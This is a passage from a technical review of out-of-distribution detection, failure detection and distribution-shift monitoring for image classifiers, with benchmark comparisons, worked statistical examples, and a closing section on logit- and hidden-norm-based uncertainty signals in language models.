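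An earlier layer may still hold information that the outputs have lost. In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) measured Mahalanobis distance at several layers of Faster R-CNN, a network that draws a box around each object and labels it. They used the street scenes and everyday photographs of PASCAL-VOC as in-distribution data and images from MS-COCO as out-of-distribution data. The distance had an AUROC of 0.915 at the last stage before the layers specific to the known classes, and 0.771 at the logits. The standard energy score had an AUROC of 0.836.

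The earlier layer outperformed the logits only when Lee and colleagues compared each box with familiar boxes that were similar in size and matched it in whether they touched the image border. Without this adjustment, the logits did slightly better (0.781 against 0.740). The result supports the criticism of classifier outputs, but it also suggests that a network trained on known classes can keep more information about unfamiliar objects than its outputs show.

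Li and colleagues tried several ways to add information that the outputs lack. Adding normalised softmax confidence to Mahalanobis distance helped on textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. A Bayesian last layer, similar to the one described earlier, became less useful as the in-distribution training set grew, because more data reduced the uncertainty about the weights and its predictions approached those of a network with fixed weights.

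Adding an extra class for unfamiliar inputs worked only when its training examples resembled the test images. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, could recognise bottles and cans as unfamiliar. It did poorly on hamsters and mice, which were closer to porcupines than to cups.

### Detecting failures instead

The strongest reply is that a deployed monitor may not need to know where an input came from. It may only need to catch the inputs on which this particular model fails, and uncertainty about the label is directly relevant to that. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call this out-of-model-scope detection. If f(x) is the model's prediction and Ω(x) the correct answer, the model's scope is

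D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

and the monitor should reject everything outside it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies the idea to vision-based aircraft landing, with a scope that contains the inputs on which the model is acceptably accurate.

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector by using the true labels of which images were in-distribution and which were OOD, then counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught. Even when all the OOD images belonged to new classes, in most of the 18 experiments it missed more than 7% of the errors, all of which were on in-distribution images.

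The percentage of a classifier's errors that an OOD detector can catch depends heavily on the mix of inputs. Suppose a classifier is 94% accurate on 10,000 familiar images and also receives 10,000 images from new classes. It misclassifies 600 familiar images and all 10,000 new ones, so a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of the errors. If only 1,000 images come from new classes, the same detector catches 62.5%. A test set with as many unfamiliar images as familiar ones can therefore make OOD detection look more useful as a safeguard than it would be where unfamiliar images are rare.

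A perfect OOD detector discards correct predictions along with incorrect ones under covariate shift. Brightening the CIFAR-10 test images by a factor of two lowered one network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. If the brightened images count as OOD, the detector rejects all of them, including the 80.4% that the network labels correctly.

Yang and colleagues compared nine detectors on 13 convolutional ImageNet networks under both definitions of success. In the first two columns of the table, the detector should accept every ImageNet image and reject every image of a new class. In the last column, it should also reject the ImageNet images that the network mislabels.

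| Average AUROC | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | Failures, ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.869 |
| Maximum logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.841 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.831 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.825 |
| ASH | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.810 |
| ReAct | 0.827 | 0.634 | 0.657 |

Softmax confidence was the best of the nine scores at detecting failures, while the maximum logit was slightly better at detecting new classes. The two scores ranked the ImageNet-OOD images almost identically, but the maximum logit ranked misclassified ImageNet images higher. This made it better at separating ImageNet images from new classes and worse at detecting failures.

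Other benchmarks also support using softmax confidence to detect failures, including the large comparison by Jaeger and colleagues described earlier. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found that none of the more advanced scores consistently beat it across medical datasets. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) also notes that methods designed for OOD detection generally do worse at detecting failures.

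Other results favor monitors that use a classifier's features over those that use its outputs. In *SENA*, Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues tested monitors on 16 pairs of familiar and novel datasets, mostly small images, and counted an alarm as correct only if the classifier was wrong. Two of the monitors compare an image's last-layer features with those recorded in training. One checks whether the features fall inside a box around those of the predicted class, and the other measures their distance from the features of correctly classified images. The Matthews correlation between alarms and errors, which is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0 for a useless one, averaged 0.73 for each of these two, 0.49 for energy and 0.44 for softmax confidence.

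Part of this gap may come from the thresholds. Ferreira and colleagues set the thresholds for energy and softmax confidence using training images, on which a classifier makes few errors, so a good score could have been given a bad threshold. AUROC comparisons such as the one by Yang and colleagues avoid this problem. The data also matter. On CIFAR and house numbers, Guérin and colleagues found that ReAct's benefits were clearest when they judged monitors by the errors caught. On the 13 ImageNet networks, however, ReAct did far worse than plain confidence.

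Combining the two kinds of score can help, mainly on far-OOD data. Li, Sha and colleagues tested their two-threshold system on CIFAR-100 using the F1 score, which rewards accepting correct predictions on familiar images and penalises accepting anything else. Softmax confidence alone scored 67.4 with near-OOD data and 57.0 with far-OOD data. Adding the best second score raised these to 67.7 and 59.2. Because they chose the best thresholds using the test data, adding a second score could not lower the F1 score. In a fairer test, they chose thresholds using CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, then tested with MNIST in its place. Confidence alone scored 24.4, ReAct alone 24.9 and the combination 26.0.

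Judging monitors by whether they catch classification errors addresses only part of the misspecification argument. Under this standard, a monitor may be right to reject an ambiguous familiar photograph that the network is unsure about, because the label has a good chance of being wrong. Accepting a shifted image with a correct label is also no longer a mistake. But a dog confidently labelled as a truck is a failure under either definition, and the logits can't be used to detect it. Some systems also need to find new classes, for example to collect training data for them, and a monitor that catches only errors doesn't separate those caused by new classes from the rest.

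### Familiar objects in unfamiliar datasets

Benchmarks can distort this comparison by marking correct decisions as errors. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of several OOD test sets for ImageNet and looked for objects from the 1,000 known classes. After they set aside the unclear cases, the share of images with such an object was:

| OOD test set | Images that contain a known object |
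|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some source classes overlap with ImageNet classes, such as "hayfield" with "hay". Other images have an object from an ImageNet class in the background. One photograph of a flying fox also showed oranges, which are an ImageNet class. A transformer recognised the oranges with enough confidence to accept the image, which the benchmark counted as a mistake. A ResNet-50 wrongly predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and so rejected the image, which the benchmark counted as correct.

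On Places, a detector that accepted 95% of the images with known objects and rejected all the others would have an FPR95 of about 57%. The ReAct experiments described earlier used both Places and Textures, so their error rates partly reflect this contamination. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their sample of Places, FPR95 fell by 19.6 points for softmax confidence and by 26.3 points for Mahalanobis distance. Contamination had therefore made the difference between the two scores look smaller than it was.

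Class overlap also weakens one of Li and colleagues' examples. They found that ImageNet models were as confident about the "striped" images in Textures as about familiar images, and treated this as a failure to detect an unfamiliar class. But according to Bitterwolf and colleagues, the stripes in that class often belong to zebras, which are an ImageNet class, so some of the confident predictions may be correct. The results on ImageNet-OOD are stronger evidence, because Yang and colleagues checked its classes and images by hand for overlap.

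Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, the test set used in several experiments described earlier, and checked each of its 5,879 images individually. This cleaning makes the measured error rates more accurate, but detectors still made many mistakes on NINCO, including confident ones. The pretrained transformer with Mahalanobis distance, for example, accepted 84% of the doughnut images as in-distribution, often confusing them with bagels.

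### Shortcuts from the image source

An OOD test set may also differ from the familiar data in camera, framing or photographic style. A detector can then score well by responding to those differences rather than to the new objects. Yang and colleagues reduced this risk by drawing ImageNet-OOD from the same larger collection as ImageNet. In their table, ASH scores 5.5 points higher than softmax confidence on OpenImage-O, which has a different source, but 0.3 points lower on ImageNet-OOD.

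They also used ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of known classes, to test how strongly detectors respond to style. A detector of new classes should accept these renditions and reject ImageNet-OOD photographs. The AUROC was 0.480 for softmax confidence, 0.404 for the maximum logit and 0.389 for energy, so the two newer scores were more likely than softmax confidence to mistake a change of style for a new class.

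A photograph of an ostrich shows the same sensitivity. Softmax confidence and energy both ranked the original above 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. The network still labelled a zoomed-in version correctly with 98% confidence, which ranked it above 95.3% of those images, but the energy score ranked it above only 83.7%.

OOD detectors can respond to blur and noise even when the network is untrained. Yang and colleagues ran seven detectors on ResNet-50s with random weights. These networks have not learned from any images, so a good detector should perform at chance. The detectors tended to flag blurred images as OOD and noisy ones as in-distribution, but they stayed near chance on ImageNet-OOD. A high score on a benchmark that uses blurred images could therefore reflect a sensitivity to blur that exists without training.

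Lee and colleagues found a larger shortcut in object detection, where the standard benchmark takes its familiar and unfamiliar images from different datasets. They applied each score to background boxes that contained no detected object. A score that responds only to objects should have an AUROC of 0.5 on these boxes. The AUROC of SAFE, a small network trained on the object detector's internal features, differed from 0.5 by up to 0.44.

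Lee and colleagues then replaced the familiar PASCAL-VOC objects with objects of the same classes from MS-COCO, which was also the source of the unfamiliar objects. SAFE's AUROC fell by 28.4 points. A drop of that size from its benchmark result of 78.6 would leave it close to chance. The AUROCs of softmax confidence and energy changed by about 2 points or less, which suggests that their weaker benchmark results depended little on the image source. The AUROC of Lee and colleagues' own score changed by 0.6 points. But with OpenImages as the unfamiliar data, their score separated the background boxes with an AUROC of 73.5, so some of its success there came from the images rather than the objects.

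## Detecting a shift across many inputs

A score that varies with the source of an image is a poor detector of new objects, but it may still help an operator notice that a camera or data supplier has changed. A monitor for such changes compares many recent inputs with many older ones, so it can use a signal too weak to classify any single input.

Suppose feature norms follow a normal distribution, and a shift lowers their mean by 0.2 standard deviations without changing their spread. The AUROC is then Φ(0.2/√2) ≈ 0.56, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is barely above chance. A threshold that rejects 5% of familiar inputs would reject only 7.4% of the shifted ones.

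The mean of many norms varies much less than a single norm. For n independent inputs, its standard error (the typical gap between the sample mean and the true mean) is 1/√n standard deviations. With 400 inputs, the standard error is 0.05 standard deviations, so the new mean lies about 4 standard errors below the old one. The table shows how often a test at the 5% significance level would detect the shift if the old mean were known exactly.

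| Inputs | Standard error | Size of the shift in standard errors | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 5.5% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 1 | 17% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 2 | 52% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 4 | 98% |

Kang and colleagues found that the size of a shift correlates with the distance from the OCS. This correlation is also a pattern in averages, so it is more useful for monitoring many inputs than for judging one.

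### A monitoring procedure

A basic monitor works in five steps:

1. Store the network's outputs on a reference sample of familiar inputs. Held-out inputs are better than training images, whose norms may be large simply because the network has memorised them.
2. Choose which numbers to compare, such as the feature norm, the largest logit or the probability of each class.
3. Run a two-sample test, which measures how surprising the difference between the reference sample and a recent batch would be if both came from the same distribution.
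4. Correct for the number of tests.
5. Raise an alarm if the corrected result is significant.

A common choice for the third step is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. If F(z) is the share of values at or below z, its statistic is

Z = max |F_reference(z) − F_recent(z)|, taken over all z

Unlike a comparison of means, this test can detect a batch in which half of the norms have risen and half have fallen.

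When several tests are run at once, the Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. A monitor that tests ten class probabilities at an overall level of 5% tests each one at 0.5%. With 400 inputs in each sample, this raises the value that Z must exceed from about 0.096 to 0.122. A Z of 0.12 would trigger an alarm if it came from a single test, but not if it came from one of ten.

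Testing the stream repeatedly causes false alarms to accumulate. An hourly test at the 5% level averages 1.2 false alarms a day even if nothing changes. Sequential tests can limit the overall chance of a false alarm while data keep arriving. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) aims to do this for the narrower question of whether a shift has made the model perform much worse than it did under normal conditions.

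### Classifier outputs as a test for shift

Rabanser and colleagues compared several ways of reducing an image to a few numbers before testing for a shift. They altered MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images with noise, rotation, zoom or adversarial changes, or removed images of one class. They varied the strength of the changes and the share of images affected, then tested samples of 10 to 10,000 images at the 5% significance level. The table shows the percentage of shifts detected. The domain classifier is a separate network trained to tell old images from new ones.

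| Numbers compared | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Predicted labels | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier's accuracy | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The softmax probabilities worked best, with a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for each class and a Bonferroni correction. An earlier theory explains why they can reveal a change in class frequencies. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on each of two classes, and a fraction p of the images belongs to the first. It then assigns a fraction 0.1 + 0.8p of the images to that class, so a fall in p from 50% to 30% lowers the predicted fraction from 50% to 34%. The theory assumes that the images within each class stay the same, but the test also worked well when they changed.

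Some shifts were much easier to detect than others. With 1,000 images, the test detected 97% of the large rotations, translations and zooms, 40% of the cases with images missing from one class, and 10% of the cases with weak noise. Shifts were also easier to detect when they altered a larger share of the images. With samples of 100, the detection rate was 64% when every image had changed and 25% when only a tenth had.

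These experiments support monitoring a classifier's outputs, but they did not test output norms. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but usually changes the norm of the logits, so the norm might reveal shifts that the probabilities do not.

Rabanser and colleagues also give examples of harmless shifts that such a test can flag. They trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects from one range of angles and tested it on photographs from the opposite range. The test detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The test even detected a difference between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, where the handwritten sixes slant slightly differently.

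To find out whether a shift is harmful, they propose labelling the images that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as new, then measuring the original classifier's accuracy on them. This required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images in the sample, but someone must be able to label them. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) mainly criticizes earlier shift detectors for raising false alarms on harmless shifts. Much of the later work therefore tries to estimate directly how much a shift harms the model's performance.

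### Average confidence and thresholds

The simplest estimate of accuracy on unlabelled data is the average softmax confidence. This average equals the true accuracy if the network is well calibrated on the new data. Shifts often make the network miscalibrated, usually overconfident.

Difference of confidences (DoC) subtracts the gap between confidence and accuracy measured on labelled familiar data. Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced, chooses a threshold t on the same kind of data so that

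share of familiar inputs with confidence above t = accuracy on familiar inputs

ATC estimates accuracy on new data as the share of inputs with confidence above t. Suppose a network has 90% accuracy and 95% average confidence on familiar data. On new data, its average confidence is 85%, and its confidence exceeds t on 75% of inputs. Average confidence then gives an estimated accuracy of 85%, DoC gives 80%, and ATC gives 75%. Garg and colleagues found ATC's estimates two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

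ATC can estimate accuracy correctly without identifying which predictions are wrong, as long as the number of correct predictions below the threshold equals the number of wrong ones above it. A shift can make these two numbers unequal.

### MaNo

Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *MANO*, summarise a whole batch with a matrix norm. Their method, MaNo, starts with the logits of N inputs for K classes and has three steps:

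1. Compute the average of −log p over all inputs and classes, where p is a softmax probability. This number is large when the network is confident.
2. If it is above 5, use the ordinary softmax probabilities. Otherwise, replace exp(q) in the softmax with 1 + q + q²/2 for each logit q, subtract the smallest result for that input, and divide by the sum.
3. Put the normalised outputs Qᵢₖ in a matrix with one row for each input, and calculate

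S = [(1/NK) Σᵢ Σₖ Qᵢₖ⁴]^(1/4)

For three classes, S is 0.33 if every prediction is uniform and 0.76 if every prediction gives one class a probability of 1. A higher score should indicate higher accuracy. The alternative in step 2 makes the outputs less extreme than the softmax does. For the logits (10, 5, 0), it gives the first class a probability of 0.77, compared with 0.99 under the softmax. However, it can also give a high probability to a class with a strongly negative logit, because q² is large for both strongly negative and strongly positive logits.

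The "norm" in MaNo is a norm of normalised outputs, not the average logit norm. Xie and colleagues prove that the score falls as the average generalised entropy of those outputs rises. With softmax normalisation, adding the same constant to all of an input's logits does not change the score.

They tested whether the score is linearly related to true accuracy across shifted datasets. The table gives R² averaged over three networks, where an R² of 1 means a perfect linear fit.

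| Training data and shift | Average confidence | ATC | MaNo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 0.916 | 0.926 | 0.996 |
| ImageNet, corrupted images | 0.981 | 0.976 | 0.993 |
| PACS, unseen image styles | 0.437 | 0.486 | 0.891 |
| Office-Home, unseen image styles | 0.768 | 0.480 | 0.854 |
| DomainNet, unseen image styles | 0.671 | 0.507 | 0.899 |

MaNo's advantage was greatest on changes of style, and its normalisation seems to explain much of the gain on PACS. For a ResNet-18, switching to ordinary softmax normalisation lowered MaNo's R² on PACS from 0.827 to 0.541. MaNo's normalisation also raised the R² of an older score, the nuclear norm (the sum of the matrix's singular values), from 0.609 to 0.851, slightly above MaNo's own. On Office-Home, MaNo did equally well with either normalisation.

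Even when R² is high, an operator who wants to estimate accuracy from the score must first fit a line to the scores and accuracies of several labelled, shifted datasets, then assume that the next shift follows the same line. ATC, by contrast, needs only labelled familiar data.

### Newer estimators

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's own outputs are biased under a shift, so estimating its error rate requires outside information. The paper's method, FRAP, also runs CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions. It rescales CLIP's predictions to match the original model's confidence, combines the two sets of predictions, and measures how well the original model agrees with the combination. As in ATC, a threshold set on familiar data turns this agreement into an estimated error rate.

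Across 18 test settings, average confidence misestimated the error rate by a mean of 12.3 percentage points, ATC by 8.5 and FRAP by 6.5. COTT, an earlier method that matches predictions to expected class frequencies, was almost as good as FRAP at 6.7. When random predictions replaced CLIP's, FRAP's mean error rose only to 8.1 points, still below ATC's, so CLIP's predictions account for only part of FRAP's advantage. FRAP did worse than average confidence on MNIST, where it was off by 12.4 points compared with 2.0.

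*ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) uses labelled familiar data to learn which regions of logit space tend to contain correct predictions. On Office-31, a set of object photographs from three sources, its accuracy estimates were off by 7.8 points on average, compared with 38.7 for average confidence and 41.6 for ATC. ATC did better on a newer ImageNet test set, where it was off by 0.75 points and ALSA by 3.2.

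One argument for ALSA is that softmax discards differences in logit magnitude. But ALSA measures closeness by the angle between logit vectors, so doubling an input's logits doesn't change ALSA's estimate. Its results are therefore evidence for using more of the information in the logits' direction, not for using their norm.

### Changes that mislead a monitor

No method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data without an assumption about the shift. If the correct labels change but the inputs don't, the network's outputs and every accuracy estimate stay the same, even if the true accuracy has changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that estimators commonly assume a fixed relationship between inputs and labels. It studies cases where the population changes and data faults appear at the same time.

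A change in class frequencies can move the average norm without any unfamiliar inputs. Suppose two equally common classes have mean norms of 10 and 8, and the overall standard deviation is 2. If the first class falls to 30% of the stream, the mean drops from 9 to 8.6. This is a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, as in the opening example, so a monitor that tracks only the mean cannot distinguish the two causes.

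Class frequencies affect accuracy estimates too. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues trained a network on a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes were rare. When the test data contained only the two rarest classes, standard estimators were wrong by an average of 27.0 points. Calibrating each predicted class separately reduced this only to 21.7. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) likewise found that average confidence generally became a less accurate estimate as the mix of predicted labels shifted.

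Correlated inputs make a batch look more informative than it is. If 400 video frames consist of 20 scenes with 20 nearly identical frames each, they carry about as much information as 20 independent images, so the standard error of the mean is about 0.22 standard deviations instead of 0.05. A test that assumes independence would raise a false alarm on about two thirds of unchanged batches. Rabanser and colleagues left correlated streams as an open problem. Keeping a single frame from each scene is a partial remedy.

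The harmless shifts in their experiments suggest that a new camera may lower every norm slightly without causing any mistakes. It is more dangerous when a new class produces confident errors but has the same distribution of norms as the known classes, because a norm monitor can't detect that shift with any number of inputs.

### When conditions and classes change together

A stream can also change in appearance and contain new classes at the same time, as when a road camera films an unknown type of vehicle in fog. Suppose a detector's threshold accepts 95% of known objects in clear weather. If fog lowers all their scores by one standard deviation, the same threshold accepts only 74% of them. If fog lowers the scores of unknown objects equally, the AUROC stays the same, but the threshold must be lowered to accept 95% of known objects again.

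In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors, including their own method, DART, on such mixtures by applying the same corruption to ImageNet and OOD images. The table shows averages over five OOD datasets and, for the corrupted images, 15 types of corruption.

| Score | AUROC, clean | AUROC, corrupted | FPR95, clean | FPR95, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
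| Softmax confidence | 0.869 | 0.728 | 44.6% | 71.6% |
| Maximum logit | 0.864 | 0.757 | 37.1% | 68.8% |
| Energy | 0.855 | 0.762 | 38.3% | 68.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 0.806 | 0.263 | 79.2% | 97.8% |
| DART | 0.961 | 0.891 | 16.0% | 19.2% |

The corruptions shifted the scores and also made known and unknown images harder to separate. A deployed detector with a fixed threshold could do even worse than these figures, because FPR95 uses a new threshold for each test and AUROC uses none. Mahalanobis distance fell far below chance, probably because its class means and covariance came from clean training images.

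DART replaces the fixed reference with two prototypes, the average feature vectors of the familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the stream. It has no labels, so it splits the first batch by softmax confidence. Otsu's method chooses the threshold that best separates the two groups' average scores, weighted by group size. Each group's mean feature vector becomes its first prototype.

In later batches, DART scores an input by its distances d_ID and d_OOD from the two prototypes:

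S(x) = 1 − d_ID / (d_ID + d_OOD)

An input 3 units from the familiar prototype and 6 from the unfamiliar one scores 0.67. DART splits the new batch by these scores, discards outliers, and moves each prototype part of the way towards the mean of its new group. It does this at several layers and averages the scores, because different corruptions damage different layers. It also periodically uses softmax confidence to check whether the two prototypes have swapped places, and swaps them back if they have.

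The main experiments suit this approach unusually well, because half of every batch was OOD, usually from a single dataset. In a test with a ResNet-50, DART's AUROC fell to 0.681 when all five OOD datasets appeared together. Lee, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that very uneven batches can also destabilise the prototypes, although with a more careful start DART still worked when only 1% of inputs were OOD. Otsu's method would still divide a batch with no OOD inputs in two, which could pull the unfamiliar prototype towards familiar images.

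## Logit magnitude in language models

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it acts as a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000. One answer therefore contains many predictions, and a detector has to combine their scores. Unlike most image classifiers, current language models typically normalise the last hidden vector just before computing the logits, as *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) notes.

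### The final normalisation

If h is the last hidden vector, with d entries, the logits are

f = W N(h), where N(h) = γ ⊙ h / RMS(h) and RMS(h) = √((1/d) Σ hᵢ² + ε)

The matrix W has one row per token, γ is a vector of learned gains, ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. N is RMSNorm, a common form of normalisation. Multiplying h by any positive number leaves N(h) the same apart from the effect of ε, as *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) points out. If every gain is 1, N(h) always has length √d. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.85, 1.13). If the gains are unequal, the length of N(h) depends on the direction of h, but still not on its length.

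The feature norm just before the logits therefore carries little information, though the logit norm can still vary. Without biases, the logit of a token with weight vector w is ‖w‖ · ‖N(h)‖ · cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and N(h). A large logit comes from a good match in direction or a long weight vector, not from a long h.

### Where norms survive

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. According to *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026), each layer in most current models normalises its own input but not the stream itself, so the stream's norm grows with depth. Anyone with access to the network can measure that norm at any layer before the final normalisation.

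Layers cannot detect the norm of the residual stream, which *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) calls "layernorm blindness". The norm still affects the result, because an update of length 5 changes the direction of a stream of length 50 much more than that of a stream of length 500. Detectors can also use the norm of each layer's update, one of the signals tested in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026). Some models also normalise the query and key vectors that attention compares, and *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) shows that this removes most of the information in their magnitude.

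A larger hidden norm can mean less confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found neurons in GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B that write mostly in directions that W maps to almost zero. Suppose h has two entries, W maps the second to zero, and the gap between the top two logits is twice the normalised first entry. Normalisation turns h = (3, 0) into (1.41, 0), which gives a softmax confidence of 0.94. If a neuron adds 4 to the second entry, the norm of h rises from 3 to 5, but normalisation shrinks the first entry to 0.85. The confidence then falls to 0.85, while the ranking of the tokens stays the same. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that such neurons had almost no effect on the output of models fine-tuned to work without normalisation, which is good evidence that they act through the norm.

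### Direct tests of hidden norms

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, measured the norm at the name of the person or thing in a factual prompt. They had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 statements such as "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", then sorted the wrong answers by how much the output changed when they blocked attention to the name.

If the change exceeded the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated", meaning that it drew on something the model had learned about the subject. One example is giving Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. They called the other errors "unassociated". The table compares both kinds with correct answers.

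| | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Norm at the subject, relative to correct answers | About 1 | As low as 0.95 |
| AUROC, probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| AUROC, classifier trained on the last hidden vector | 0.69 | 0.93 |

The norm was slightly smaller when the model had little information about the subject, but it did not distinguish false associations from true ones. Associated errors were also more common for well-known subjects, making up about 29% of errors on the most popular subjects and about 1% on the least popular. The sorting may make answer probability look less reliable than it is, because blocking the name can change the output most when the model was already confident.

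*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found even less difference in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. The hidden norm averaged 1,665 for correct answers, 1,627 for wrong ones and 1,636 for refusals. The standard deviations for correct and wrong answers were 312 and 184. If both groups were normally distributed, the norm would separate them with an AUROC of only about 0.54.

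*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) trained simple classifiers to recognise various concepts from hidden vectors. Scaling the vectors to unit length barely reduced accuracy, while classifiers that used only the norm stayed near chance. This held even for Gemma models, whose norms vary much more than those of Llama and Qwen. The experiment did not test whether norms reflect how familiar an input is. It did show that the first few tokens of a prompt can have very different norms from later ones, so a comparison that mixes token positions may mostly measure position.

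How activation is distributed seems to reveal familiarity better than its total size. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four Polish models about famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. One of the scores was the inverse participation ratio,

IPR = Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ²

for the activations aᵢ in one layer. The vectors (3, 0, 0, 0) and (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) both have norm 3, but their ratios are 1 and 0.25. The better of this ratio and a related entropy separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00, before the model had written any of its answer. These figures use the best layer for each model, chosen after seeing the results. Choosing the layer on half of the athletes and testing on the other half still gave 0.93 to 0.97.

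For famous athletes, however, the same scores identified wrong answers no better than the entropy of the first token's probabilities did. The models also rarely used the information to decline a question. In an audit of 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of whom were obscure or invented, only two answers were refusals.

Hidden states may add little to output signals for detecting a language model's errors. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined the available output signals into a strong baseline. Adding hidden states to this baseline raised the AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones.

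### Facts and wording

In image classification, a low probability usually means that the network is uncertain which label is correct, but in text it may only mean that there are several good ways to continue. An answer to "Who wrote *Hamlet*?" could begin with "Shakespeare", "William" or "The", and if these are equally likely, none can have a probability above one third. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking Llama 2 to name a president. The most likely first token had a probability of 0.377, because the model had learned the names of many presidents. The model was more confident when asked about the future of the universe, because it had learned only one hypothesis about it.

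Semantic entropy deals with wording by sampling several answers and grouping those with the same meaning. If group Cₖ has total probability p(Cₖ), the score is

H = −Σₖ p(Cₖ) log p(Cₖ)

If five equally likely answers split three to two, H = 0.67, and if all five agree, H = 0. But H is also 0 if the model makes the same mistake all five times.

### Logits as evidence

Ma, Chen and colleagues argue that softmax discards the strength of the evidence behind a prediction. A model that has seen a question three times with three different answers could produce the same probabilities as one that has seen it 3,000 times. Their method, LogTokU (logits-induced token uncertainty), treats the K largest logits α₁, …, α_K as amounts of evidence. With α₀ as their sum, it computes two uncertainties for each token:

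- AU = −Σₖ (αₖ/α₀) · [ψ(αₖ + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1)]
- EU = K / Σₖ (αₖ + 1)

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm for large inputs. AU is high when the evidence is spread over several tokens, and EU is high when there is little evidence in total. The president question should have high AU and low EU, because there is plenty of evidence but it is spread over several answers. A token's reliability is 1/(AU · EU), and an answer's reliability is the average over its least reliable tokens.

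Ma, Chen and colleagues compared this score with others on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. They counted an answer as correct if it scored high enough on an automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer.

| Score | AUROC, range over six Llama models |
|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.612–0.684 |
| Entropy of token probabilities | 0.640–0.725 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.492–0.629 |
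| LogTokU | 0.697–0.798 |

LogTokU beat entropy on every model, by 2.4 to 7.5 percentage points. It is less clear that the strength of evidence explains the gain. Ma, Chen and colleagues use the following two pairs of logits to illustrate a change of scale, but the second pair is the first with 10 added to each logit:

| Top two logits | Softmax probabilities | AU | EU | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
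| (20, 18) | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.050 | 29 |
| (30, 28) | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.033 | 44 |

They suggest that cross-entropy controls this common level, because they can rewrite the loss as a sum that includes a penalty on the logits. But rewriting the loss does not change it, and cross-entropy leaves the common level free, as it does for the energy score. Its derivatives with respect to the logits sum to zero, so a gradient step taken directly on the logits would not change their average.

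Subtracting the average row of W from every row would change the model's LogTokU scores without changing its token probabilities or the text it writes. If the common level of the logits does indicate familiarity, it must do so through side effects of training, and one would have to test each model to confirm this.

The reliability formula also gives a high score when either uncertainty is low. An answer can therefore be rated reliable when the model has little evidence but strongly prefers one token, although Ma, Chen and colleagues describe this case as risky.

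### Semantic Energy

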